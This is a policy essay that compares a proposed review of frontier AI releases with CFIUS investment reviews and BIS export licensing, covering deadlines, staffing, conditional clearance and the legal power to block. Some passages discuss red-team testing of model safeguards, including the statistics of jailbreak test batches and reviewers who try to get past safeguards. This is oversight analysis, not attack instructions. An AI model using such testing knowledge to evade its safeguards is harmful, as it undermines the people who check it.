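BIS has lost many of the people who process licences. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation, found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the unit that handles licensing and rule-writing had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. BIS's total headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. A larger budget for 2026 went mostly to enforcement.

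Management decisions also played a part, according to the same investigation. Early in 2025, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months. Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although his predecessors had rarely dealt with individual applications. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences partly to the shutdown and to a 15% drop in applications.

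BIS's average wait had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the pause and most of the departures, so neither can explain most of the rise from 38 days. The wait didn't shorten in 2025 even though applications fell 15%, which may be because the departures and extra approvals used up the time saved by the lighter workload.

BIS already had little spare capacity. GAO found that the licensing side had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. That raised the yearly load from about 114 applications per post to about 174. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. It still averaged 38 days per application in 2023, so having no backlog one year is poor evidence that an office can handle more work the next.

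Britain has also missed its export licensing targets. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) lists these as 70% of standard applications processed within 20 working days and 99% within 60. In 2025 the unit processed 53% within 20 days and 91% within 60 on its new computer system, and 51% and 72% on the old one. By early 2026 the figures for the new system had risen to 66% and 92%. The unit blames more complicated cases, wider sanctions and the work of running two systems at once.

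The median British application in early 2026 took 16 days on the new system, but roughly one in 12 exporters waited more than 60 working days. These long waits are visible because the British unit reports how many cases miss each target, whereas a single average like the one BIS reports would hide them. AI reviewers should publish figures like Britain's and avoid changing computer systems just as a new law takes effect.

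### What happens when time runs out

Suppose a 30-day deadline arrives and officials have finished testing a model's hacking abilities but not its knowledge of biology. The law's default rule then determines whether the developer can launch, and this rule affects the developer more than the length of the deadline does.

If the reviewer's silence clears a release after 30 days, the developer can launch on day 31. The encryption rule of January 2000 worked this way, and it gave companies a date they could plan around. Officials who are worried about a release have to object before the deadline. But an overworked office may let a harmful model through, or object to a harmless one because it hasn't finished testing and doesn't want the blame.

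If the developer can't release the model without a reply, it has to keep waiting when the reviewer misses the deadline, as exporters do when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is late. Officials can then stop a launch without making a decision, giving reasons or issuing a refusal that the developer could appeal. They also lose very little from a delay that costs the developer money.

When parties withdraw and refile a CFIUS notice, the review restarts with a new deadline, so nobody misses the old one. This can benefit both sides if they are close to agreeing on security terms. But without a limit on restarts, the developer can't rely on any date, and the reviewer will officially have met every deadline however long the review takes.

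A developer has more certainty with a 90-day limit that clears the model if the reviewer hasn't answered than with a 30-day limit that leaves it blocked. The surveyed exporters already have a 90-day limit, yet some have waited four times as long.

BIS applies the opposite default inside the government, where a department that misses its 30-day limit counts as having no objection. This stops one slow department from holding up the others, but it would be risky in an AI review if the late department employed the only biologists. The rule could make an exception for tests that only one agency can perform, and require that agency's head to explain in writing why the tests aren't finished.

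What happens when the reviewer misses a deadline should depend, like the length of the notice period, on whether the developer could undo the release. If the model is hosted, the developer should be free to release it once the deadline passes. Officials could extend that deadline at most once, and would have to give a written reason. If the developer plans to publish the weights of a model with new dangerous abilities, an unfinished test is a good reason to wait. The case could then pass automatically to a named senior official, who would have ten days to decide and give reasons. If that official also missed the deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision. The judge would not have to assess the model.

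The law also has to prevent officials from putting off the deadline in other ways. Officials could have two days to reject an incomplete filing, after which it would count as complete. The review period could pause while the developer answers a question, but not while officials wait for a colleague's approval.

### Fast tracks and the 2026 licensing bill

Governments often respond to delays by creating a faster route for applicants they trust. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) traces CFIUS's Known Investor Program, a pilot that collects investors' details in advance, to a presidential policy of February 2025. The policy called for a fast track, based on "objective standards", for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury announced in May 2025 that it would create one, but in February 2026 it was still asking the public how the programme should work. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US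 expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported in September that the full programme would start in 2027, about two years after the President asked for it.

The law firm Pillsbury says the programme's eligibility criteria are strict and applicants must supply far more information than a normal filing requires. It expects the programme to benefit mainly frequent filers from countries CFIUS considers low-risk. A company that buys one American business every ten years would have little reason to apply.

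A fast track suits CFIUS because much of the risk in a deal comes from the buyer, and officials can learn about a buyer in advance. In an AI review, much of the risk comes from what the new model can do, which officials can't test until the model exists. Yearly filings about the developer could save some time, but a much more capable model would still need the full set of tests. Moving some developers to the front of the queue would also make the others wait longer, unless the reviewer hires more people or the advance information reduces the total work.

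Congress could also set a stricter deadline. In 2026, Democratic Representative Gregory Meeks and Republican Representative Darrell Issa introduced a bill on the BIS backlog. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, the bill would require BIS to decide applications within 90 days, report to Congress, and be audited by the Comptroller General, who runs GAO.

BIS already has a 90-day limit, so repeating it will achieve little by itself. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention any consequence for missing it. The reports and the audit are more promising, particularly if they show how many applications are pending and at what stage. An auditor could then find out whether the applications are waiting for a licensing officer, another department or a political appointee. More staff would help with the first two kinds of delay but not the third.

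### An illustrative workload

As an illustration of what a deadline requires, suppose ten developers each submit four models a year and each review takes 30 days. The average number of models under review at once is the number submitted each year multiplied by the review time in years, which is 40 × 30/365, or about 3.3.

| Average review time | Models under review at once, on average | Teams needed to have enough about 95% of the time |
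|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.3 | 6 |
| 62 days (BIS's average in 2025) | 6.8 | 11 |
| 83 days (CFIUS's average for cases closed in investigation) | 9.1 | 14 |

The last column assumes that filings arrive at random and that each model occupies one team for the whole review. With 30-day reviews, an office would have an average of 3.3 models under review at a time. If it had three teams, it would have more models than teams about 42% of the time. In practice, launches would probably come in bunches, since developers watch their rivals' release dates and sometimes launch several models together, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

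A team that spends three weeks testing a model and then waits two months for approval can start on another model while it waits. But open cases still take up time, because someone has to answer the developer's questions, keep the connection to the model working and repeat tests if the model changes.

Sorting the filings by difficulty would reduce the reviewers' load. If officials cleared two-thirds of the models in ten days and took 45 days for the difficult third, the average review would last about 22 days. An average of 2.4 models would be under review at once, even though the difficult ones would get 50% more time than under a uniform 30-day rule.

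Review time also has to fit the pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. A 91-day review, the median for CFIUS investigations, would have taken about 60% of that time. Anthropic would have had to submit a finished Fable 5.2 by 10 August to keep its November date. Mythos 5.1 came out in late September, so officials would have been reviewing two generations of the company's models at once for several weeks.

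A 30-day review would have taken about 20% of the interval. The delay could be shorter than 30 days, because the developer can run its own final tests during the review. A long review also reduces security when the new model has better safeguards than the old one, because customers keep using the old one while they wait.

### What a 30-day promise requires

A workable 30-day schedule might give officials two days to check the filing and confirm they can use the model, then two weeks to test it. The developer would then have five days to fix any problems. Officials would spend the next five days testing the fixes and the last four reaching a decision. The 14-day limit that developers wanted in spring 2026 would barely cover the first round of tests and leave no time to test fixes.

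Each team might need two specialists in hacking, two in biology and chemistry, one person to try to get past the safeguards, and a leader to write up the results. An average of 3.3 models under review would occupy about 20 people. The office would need 36 people for six teams, plus lawyers, engineers and managers. In quiet weeks the spare teams could write new tests, which the office would need anyway because the old ones become too easy as models improve.

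Staff losses would quickly make the deadline harder to keep. If this office lost a fifth of its testers, roughly the share that BIS's licensing unit lost, it could form only four full teams. It would then have more models than teams about 24% of the time, up from 5%. A legislature that writes a 30-day limit into law should give the office a multi-year budget and enough freedom to set pay that it can compete with AI companies for specialists.

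The teams would also need secure computers. If officials send classified test questions to a model on a developer's ordinary servers, the developer could see the questions. The government needs either its own machines that can run the model or a protected area inside the developer's data centre, with enough capacity for six reviews at once. It should have the computers ready and security clearances granted to the staff who will use them before the first filing arrives.

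GAO found that information about a single export licence application could be spread over several systems, some classified and some not. Energy Department officials said that searching them took a long time, and only a limited number of staff could open one important site. Officials in the reviewing departments sometimes recommended denying a licence just to get more information, which they would receive once the formal dispute process began. A reviewer of frontier AI could avoid these problems by keeping the filing, the test results and any intelligence in one system that every member of the team can use.

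Finally, the developer must provide access that works on the first day, including to a version with weaker safeguards. If the connection takes a week to set up, officials lose about half of the first round of testing. The developer could supply a nearly finished version two weeks before the formal filing, so engineers can connect it and run automated tests. The reviewer should include those two weeks when it reports how long its reviews take, because they would be part of the real wait.

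The developer may also change the model during the review. If it fixes a single safeguard, officials should need only a few extra days to test the repair. If it submits a more capable model, the review period should restart, because the earlier results no longer describe the model that the public will receive.

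## Clearing a release on conditions

After testing a model, officials may find it too dangerous to launch as planned but acceptable with fewer initial customers or a stronger safeguard. They then have to write down what the developer must do, get its agreement, and keep checking that it complies. CFIUS has done this for decades through mitigation agreements with foreign buyers of US businesses. Negotiating an agreement usually takes weeks or months, but monitoring can last as long as the buyer owns the business.

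### From a risk finding to a signed agreement

According to CFIUS's page on mitigation, the committee may attach conditions only after determining that no other law deals adequately with the risk and that the conditions would resolve it. Officials must also be able to verify that the company is complying and to enforce the terms if it isn't. An AI law could borrow this test. A developer's promise to block a stated share of dangerous test requests would pass, but a promise to "prevent misuse" would fail because nobody could say what would prove compliance.

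The Treasury and at least one other agency with an interest in the deal negotiate the terms. The government often writes the first draft, and companies complain that the drafters can misunderstand how the business works. A company then needs time to ask its engineers whether it could follow the terms.

Buyers have a good reason to answer quickly while they are waiting to close a deal, but they may prefer to stall once it has closed. In April 2024 the Treasury proposed that parties should normally answer each draft within three business days. Several commenters said this was too short, and one warned that companies might accept terms they hadn't properly analysed. In *Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements, and Other Procedures* (Federal Register, 2024), the Treasury dropped the automatic deadline. The official who runs the Committee's staff may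 still set a deadline of at least three business days in a particular case. If the parties miss it, CFIUS can reject their notice, and they have to file again.

One commenter wanted CFIUS to have a deadline for proposing its terms. The Treasury replied that this wasn't feasible because the Committee has to coordinate staff and experts across nine agencies. As a result, a company may get three days to answer a draft that officials took several weeks to write. In a 30-day AI review, a late draft would leave the developer little time to respond. The reviewer could avoid this by publishing standard conditions in advance, so the two sides would only have to negotiate the numbers and any unusual terms.

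The agencies that will monitor an agreement normally sign it. Seven agencies signed the 15 agreements under which CFIUS cleared notices filed in 2025. The Treasury has helped monitor every new agreement since 2019, usually with a more specialised department in the lead. If the parties refuse to sign, CFIUS can impose conditions by order. It can also impose temporary conditions while it finishes a review.

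### What the agreements require

Many agreements limit access. They may bar the foreign owner from certain technology or customer data, or require approval before foreign visitors enter a site. Some also make the American business keep its computer networks separate from the owner's, so that the owner's staff can't reach protected files through a shared system.

Other measures put someone inside the company to monitor compliance. A security officer handles the daily work, and a security director may sit on the board. The government must approve both. In some cases an American proxy votes the foreign owner's shares. CFIUS expects these people to meet officials without other company representatives present and to act in the interest of national security, even though the company pays them.

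A company must notify the government before making some changes, such as moving its data storage, and can proceed only if officials do not object. Agreements can also require the company to keep supplying a product to the government.

GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit of how agencies monitor these agreements, examined 19 of them, too few to represent all agreements. Seventeen required the company to hire people who met set criteria, 16 let officials enter and inspect, 11 required written policies or procedures, and 8 required an outside auditor or monitor. One gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a resident US citizen with no other nationality and eligible for a Secret clearance.

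Some conditions are much easier to check than others. All four supply agreements in the sample required companies to keep making the product and to tell officials about certain developments. Defense Department officials said that monitoring such an agreement might just mean confirming that the company still makes the item, even if the item is vital. Agreements about data take more work to monitor, because officials have to examine technical controls that can fail without anyone noticing. Most conditions on an AI model would be similarly hard to check.

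### How often CFIUS uses conditions

CFIUS used mitigation agreements to clear 15 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or about 7%. It adopted some form of mitigation for 25 notices, including those 15. Of the other ten, seven concerned deals that the parties abandoned, and three involved temporary measures while CFIUS was still reviewing the deal.

The 7% figure understates how often a deal ends in an agreement, because the total includes a deal again each time its parties withdraw and refile a notice. Parties refiled 37 notices within the year. Without those repeats there were about 170 deals, and the 15 agreements make up roughly 9% of them. Parties refiled another 14 withdrawn notices in 2026, so those deals had no final result in the 2025 figures. Also excluding these raises the share to nearly 10%. Some of those 14 deals probably ended in agreements that will count towards 2026.

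Even with this correction, conditions have become less common. The uncorrected share was about 14% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, then fell to 8% in 2024, according to *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dechert. The biggest drop therefore came before the Trump administration took office and announced a new policy on mitigation.

### Who watches the agreements

Agreements accumulate because most have no end date. GAO found that the number in force grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, after ending 23 that year.

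Staffing had not kept up by the time of GAO's audit. The Defense Department wanted each officer to handle about 15 agreements, but each had about 27. With around 220 working days in a year, an officer had about eight days a year for each agreement, compared with nearly 15 under the department's goal. Energy Department officials sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in their own field because they lacked the resources.

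Treasury officials told GAO that they should generally visit a company at least once a year, but that for many agreements they visited only about once every three years. At the time, the Treasury was roughly doubling its monitoring staff. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes a senior Treasury official telling companies to expect more site visits. Pillsbury counts 79 visits in 2024 but only 40 in 2025. If each visit covered a different agreement, visiting them all at the 2025 rate would take almost six years.

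Fewer visits don't necessarily mean worse monitoring, since officials also read audits, question security officers and hold some inspections by video. They may also have spent their time on the riskiest companies. The long government shutdown in late 2025 probably prevented some visits. But an outside auditor works under contract to the company, and a site visit lets officials check the auditor's account themselves.

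GAO also found that the Committee had no documented process for deciding on enforcement or for reviewing whether old agreements were still needed. Officials said disagreements between agencies delayed action on violations, and requests to end an agreement typically took many months. The Committee has since agreed to consider every two years whether to end each agreement. GAO reports that enforcement procedures were still in draft in April 2025. That August, GAO was asked in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) to examine monitoring again, including whether agencies had enough staff.

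### The T-Mobile penalty and other breaches

T-Mobile US, a mobile phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with its rival Sprint. According to CFIUS's enforcement page, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security and in 2024 announced a $60 million penalty, its largest to date.

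Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) gives the company's side. T-Mobile blamed technical problems while combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problem affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the data never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter promptly. CFIUS plainly disagreed about the reporting. The public can't judge how serious the leak was, because neither side has released the details.

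The penalty came about three years after the last incident and was roughly 0.3% of the $23 billion T-Mobile paid for Sprint. Still, it showed that CFIUS would penalise a company for reporting late as well as for losing control of data.

Penalties in 2024 totalled $87.75 million, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). In one case, a company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders had all its independent directors removed, which left the security director's seat empty and the board's security committee defunct. An AI developer could similarly dissolve the team that runs its safeguards, so an agreement should make it a breach to leave a required post empty.

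For a first, accidental and limited violation that did no harm, CFIUS officials may send a letter instead of imposing a fine. The letter records the violation and can count against the company if it breaks the terms again. CFIUS can also negotiate a plan to fix the problem, require the company to file its future deals for up to five years, seek a court order or, in some circumstances, take away the safe harbour and review the deal again.

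For agreements signed since 26 December 2024, the Treasury Department has raised the maximum fine for each violation to the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, and the value of the violator's stake in the American business. An AI release has no purchase price, so the law would need another measure, such as revenue from the model during the breach.

CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025, although officials found some companies breaking their terms. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this doesn't prove CFIUS imposed none. Fenwick, another law firm, thinks it may indicate lighter enforcement but warns companies not to count on it.

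### Why Washington turned against open-ended agreements

In his *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump announced that the government would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. More generally, he wanted agreements to consist of concrete actions that companies could finish by a set date. His stated reasons were to reduce uncertainty for investors, cut administrative burden and make government more efficient. He also wanted officials to spend more time helping investors from partner countries.

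GAO's findings support part of this case. An officer monitoring 27 agreements can't give much attention to the most dangerous one, and a company may spend years proving that it protects a technology that no longer matters.

A one-time action works when it can remove the risk, as when the foreign buyer sells the subsidiary that holds sensitive data or replaces suspect software. But if the buyer keeps the subsidiary, the risk that it will look at the data lasts as long as it owns the company. If the government could require only one-time actions, it would have to refuse the deal or clear it without continuing protection. It would also lose the regular reports that might reveal a problem early.

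Practice has changed less than the memorandum suggests. A&O Shearman reports that CFIUS ended 25 agreements in 2024, before the policy, and 23 in 2025. The administration also went beyond short-term conditions by taking a golden share, a single share with special veto rights, in U.S. Steel.

### Export licences and end-use checks

Export licences often carry conditions too. BIS may forbid a buyer to resell a machine, move it to another factory or use it for military work. The exporter has to pass these conditions on in writing to whoever must follow them. Under its penalty guidance, BIS counts an actual or possible violation of a licence as an "apparent violation", the starting point for deciding on a penalty.

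BIS tests the conditions through end-use checks. Before BIS decides on an application, officials may visit the buyer to see whether it exists and could plausibly use the item as claimed. After delivery, they may visit again to see whether the item is where it should be and how the buyer is using it. BIS stations a few export control officers abroad and uses embassy staff or visiting agents elsewhere.

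These visits need the foreign government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS starts adding a company to its Unverified List if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which has much stricter licence requirements. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because it still couldn't complete theirs.

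A visit doesn't always test the licence conditions. A 2004 GAO audit found that officials had made post-delivery checks for only about 6% of licences for countries of concern. The officials who visited often didn't check the conditions and lacked the technical training to assess them, and some buyers didn't know what the conditions were. The audit is old, but a reviewer of AI models could easily repeat these mistakes by sending a generalist to inspect a data centre without a copy of the agreement. The reviewer should follow the 2022 policy and treat a developer's refusal to allow a check as a breach in itself.

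### Six conditions for a frontier model

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with strong hacking abilities and run it on the developer's own computers. A reviewer could clear the release on the six conditions below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | What would prove compliance | What would count as breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged access:** only customers on an agreed list may use the model for the first 30 days | Access logs that match the list, checked by an outside auditor | Anyone else gets access, or the developer opens the next stage early |
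| **User vetting:** only organisations that the developer has checked may use the model with weaker safeguards | A file on each organisation, and test applications from officials posing as unsuitable customers | The developer grants access before finishing its checks, or leaves it on after learning that a customer lied |
| **Tested safeguards:** the public version must block 99% of a secret set of dangerous requests | Monthly tests that officials run on the live product without warning | The developer weakens a safeguard without permission, or fails to repair one within five days of a failed test |
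| **Incident reports:** the developer must report serious misuse within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | An internal incident log that matches the reports, and a protected way for employees to contact officials | A report is late, missing or misleading |
| **Retesting:** officials must test any update that raises scores on dangerous tasks or changes a safeguard before customers get it | A register of every version in use, with its test results and a digital fingerprint | Customers are using a version that isn't in the register, or the developer has signed a false certificate |
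| **End date:** the conditions lapse after 12 months unless officials renew them in writing, with reasons | A published expiry date and any renewal decision | The developer drops a condition early, or officials enforce one after it has lapsed |

The staged-access condition should state whether officials can remove a name from the customer list or only read it. This was never clear in the limited previews of June 2026. The condition should also let the developer move to the next stage on the agreed date unless officials object in writing, because a 30-day stage could otherwise last indefinitely.

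User vetting will sometimes fail even if the developer does everything right, because a spy can set up a convincing company. The agreement should therefore penalise a developer for skipping a check or ignoring a warning, but not for being deceived by a convincing fake. If every deception were a breach, the developer would have a strong reason to turn away small security firms and serve only well-known ones.

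A successful jailbreak shouldn't automatically breach the safeguard condition. No developer can promise that a safeguard will stop every attack, and one that tried would probably be in breach within days. An agreed test score is fairer, but officials have to allow for chance. Suppose they send 1,000 jailbreak attempts to a model that blocks 99% of such attempts. It would let through ten on average, but more than ten about 42% of the time. If officials fail the model only when more than 15 get through, a safeguard that just meets the 99% standard will fail about 5% of the time. After a failure, they could repeat the test with new requests before declaring a breach.

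A fixed set of requests also becomes less useful as attackers invent new methods. Officials should regularly add new requests, including ones based on techniques that outside researchers report. A good agreement would set a deadline for the developer to respond to a discovery like the one Amazon's researchers made about Fable 5, so that officials don't have to choose between ignoring the discovery and shutting the model down.

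Incident reporting works only if an honest report doesn't make things worse for the developer. T-Mobile's agreement covered both unauthorised access and late reporting, so a company in its position might fear that a prompt report would be evidence against it. The AI agreement could promise a lower penalty for breaches the developer reports and a much higher one for breaches it hides. CFIUS already considers prompt disclosure when it sets penalties.

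The retesting condition has to exempt trivial updates. The developer could certify these as harmless, much as encryption exporters certified their upgrades in 2000. The digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, lets an inspector confirm that customers are using the version in the register.

The end date limits the government as well as the developer. Renewing the conditions should require evidence that the model still adds to the risk, given the newer models available by then. If a serious incident occurs shortly before the end date, officials could extend the conditions once, for 30 days, while they investigate.

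Almost none of these conditions work if the developer publishes the weights, because it then has no control over the safeguards and no access logs to show an auditor. A condition on such a release has to be one the developer can meet before publication, such as a month of hosted access while outside researchers look for dangerous uses.

### Whether conditions outlive the people who watch them

Critics of conditional clearance argue that it lets officials approve something risky today in return for monitoring that nobody will do properly in five years. The caseloads at the Defense Department and the fall in site visits strongly support this argument. Staff turnover makes the problem worse. One commenter on the 2024 rule asked CFIUS to keep a record of how each agreement should work in practice, because the people who enforce it may not be the ones who negotiated it.

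Defenders of conditional clearance usually reply that without conditions, every hard case would become a block. In 2025, CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements. Parties abandoned seven other deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it proposed, and President Trump prohibited two more deals filed that year. The government therefore in effect stopped nine deals. Without conditions, it would presumably have stopped some of the 15 as well.

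Dechert counts 35 notices that CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, cleared with conditions in 2023, and 15 in 2025. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the number of deals effectively blocked rose in 2025, possibly because more of the filings were sensitive. There were only nine such deals in total, so blocks can't account for most of the fall in conditional clearances. Officials may have cleared more deals unconditionally, or received fewer that needed conditions. The figures can't show whether any of the cleared deals were dangerous.

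Conditions on AI releases are worth having if the reviewer limits how many it has to monitor. In the earlier example, ten developers each release four models a year. If a third of those releases need conditions, the reviewer will make about 13 new agreements a year. If each agreement lasts 12 months, officials will be monitoring about 13 at any time. If agreements never expire, they will be monitoring about 67 after five years. At the Defense Department's goal of 15 agreements per officer, the office would need one officer in the first case and four or five in the second. AI agreements would probably take more work than the average CFIUS agreement, so both staffing figures are likely too low, but the second would still be about five times the first.

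The reviewer could also automate some of the checking. A computer can send test requests to a live model every night and compare the version register with what customers are using, whereas a CFIUS officer may have to fly to a factory to inspect a locked room. People would still have to investigate failures, visit data centres and interview staff.

Each agreement should name the officer responsible for it and a deputy, and briefly explain why officials wanted each condition. If an officer already has a full caseload, the office should have to end an old agreement or hire someone before it signs a new one. If it can do neither, officials should decide on the release as though the developer had made no promise.

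## Giving the reviewer power to block

Without the legal power to block a release, officials cannot stop it even when they can find no conditions that would make it acceptable or have nobody free to monitor compliance. CFIUS and BIS have been backed by such a power for decades. CFIUS cases rarely end in a formal prohibition, but companies often drop a deal once they expect one.

### Deals that end before the President decides

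From 2016 to 2025, parties filed 2,263 notices with CFIUS, and presidents issued nine decisions, or about one for every 250 notices. None of the nine concerned the 791 notices filed from 2021 to 2023.

Parties withdrew 216 of those 791 notices after an investigation had begun. That number overstates the effect of the veto, because many parties refiled and some gave up for commercial reasons. In 2025, parties abandoned three deals for commercial reasons and seven over security concerns, compared with the two that the President prohibited.

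A company that expects to lose has good reason to withdraw. The President must announce a prohibition publicly, whereas CFIUS must keep a filing confidential, so a buyer who leaves early avoids being named as a security threat. Withdrawal also saves officials the work of preparing a case for the President. But outsiders can't tell whether the danger was real, and no court examines the evidence.

An AI developer might likewise shelve a model after a private warning from officials. That is a good result if the officials are right about the danger. The reviewer should at least publish how many releases developers dropped after an objection, and what kind of danger officials had raised in each case.

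### Export licences denied, returned or left waiting

BIS refuses far more often than presidents do, though still rarely. It denied 2% of the 37,943 licence applications it handled in fiscal 2023, according to MarineLink's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report. That is roughly 760 denials, more than 60 a month.

The other 98% included both approvals and applications that BIS returned without acting on them. BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives a total for the year but doesn't divide it into approvals, denials and returns. The 2023 denial rate is therefore a poor guide to how often exporters now fail to get a licence.

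BIS can return an application because the exporter needs no licence and may ship at once. It can also return one that lacks something BIS wants, and then the exporter still can't ship. That exporter is no better off than one whose application BIS denied, and may be worse off, because BIS doesn't have to send the letter of reasons required before a denial and the 90-day period starts again.

Delay can have the same effect without appearing in the figures. Nvidia said on 14 July 2025 that the US government had assured it of licences to sell its H20 chip in China. About two weeks later, sources told MarineLink that BIS had issued none.

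A licensing office can also become much stricter without any change in the law. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. In three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16. At the earlier average pace it would have granted nearly 400. BIS presents this as an end to "rubber-stamping", but it doesn't say how many exporters applied, so part of the fall may be due to companies no longer applying.

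A reviewer of AI models should count approvals, denials, withdrawals and unfinished cases separately. It should also separate the filings it returned because the model needed no review from those it returned because it considered them incomplete.

### Who decides, and who can overturn the decision

Only the President can prohibit an investment, and courts can't review the findings behind the decision.

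If BIS denies a licence, the exporter can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, whose decision is final. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court. An exporter can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows, but these claims are much harder to win than a claim that BIS misjudged the evidence.

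Courts have nonetheless required the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's property. Ralls sued after President Obama ordered it to give up its wind farm projects in 2012. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had violated the company's right to due process. Officials should have told Ralls what they were deciding, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court rejected the argument that Ralls had lost this right by buying the projects without first asking CFIUS to review them.

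The ruling gave Ralls a chance to answer the case against it, but no right to see classified evidence. The court did not consider whether the wind farms endangered the Navy site. The two sides settled in 2015.

An AI developer facing a block would want to know which test its model had failed and how badly. If the test is classified, officials could withhold the questions and still disclose the type of ability tested, the score and any unclassified findings. They could also let an engineer with a security clearance see the rest. With this information, the developer might point out that the testers had used an old version of the model or credited it with work a human did.

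Relying on *Ralls* alone for the right to see and answer the evidence would be risky. Ralls already owned the projects, so it had property to protect. Under a licensing rule, the government could argue that a developer has no property right in a permission that officials are free to refuse. An AI statute should therefore grant the right explicitly.

The statute should also name the official who signs a block, and that person shouldn't run the testing team. A workable standard would require evidence that the release would substantially increase the risk of a named harm, and that no enforceable condition would reduce the risk enough. A court with access to the classified record could then check, within perhaps 30 days, whether the evidence supports the finding. Judges would probably defer to the testers on technical points, but the official would still have to write down a reason that could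 stand up to scrutiny from outside the agency.

### Enforcing an order against Jupiter Systems

Even a lawful order may achieve little if what it forbids has already happened. President Trump's order of 8 July 2025 gave the Chinese company Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter Systems, which it had owned since 2020. The order immediately restricted Suirui's access to Jupiter's private technical information. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, according to Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm. Suirui still had not sold by 9 February 2026, when the Justice Department sued. The department described this as the first suit brought in a federal district court to enforce an order of this kind.

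According to the Congressional Research Service, Suirui said that it was willing to sell on reasonable terms and that CFIUS had shown it only a summary of the evidence, not the full unclassified record it believed *Ralls* required. Suirui also argued that there was no emergency, since it had owned Jupiter for years and the government hadn't shown that it had done anything harmful. The Justice Department replied that the district court had no power to consider the due process argument.

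On 26 May 2026, the judge decided that Suirui could raise the constitutional defence but that it would probably fail, because CFIUS's letters had disclosed the concerns and the unclassified evidence. The judge could not review the President's findings, and both sides accepted this. The judge appointed a receiver, an independent manager, to run Jupiter under the court's supervision while the case continues.

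More than ten months had passed since the President's order, and nearly six years since the purchase. Suirui could keep anything it had learned about Jupiter's equipment by then.

A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw. Anthropic shut down both of its models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require companies to build in a way to shut down their systems, according to a critical opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. But once a developer has published a model's weights, neither a switch nor a receiver can recover the copies, so a block on that kind of release has to come before publication.

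### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic relied on export law, which controls the transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners. A person who uses a hosted model sends it a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives the model itself.

The government's easiest case is for controlling the weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A control on weights could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, and might deny access to the weights to some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. It wouldn't apply to ordinary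 customers.

The government could instead argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An article in Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. That person would have obtained controlled information without getting access to the weights. Foreign companies can also ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, which transfers some of the original model's abilities to theirs.

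These arguments support controls on particular answers or customers better than they support a ban on every foreign user. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce's letter named the two models but didn't identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone doesn't amount to receiving it. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Learning from a model's answers takes similar effort.

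BIS's own advice is another obstacle. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Critics of the letter say Congress wouldn't need to grant a power that BIS already had. The government could answer that legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and that a bill that hasn't become law proves little about an older statute.

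Commerce's best factual argument is that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had strong hacking abilities that a foreign intelligence service might want. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives this concern some basis. But the regulation Commerce cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, and a law firm in Canada or a hospital in Japan has no obvious connection to that.

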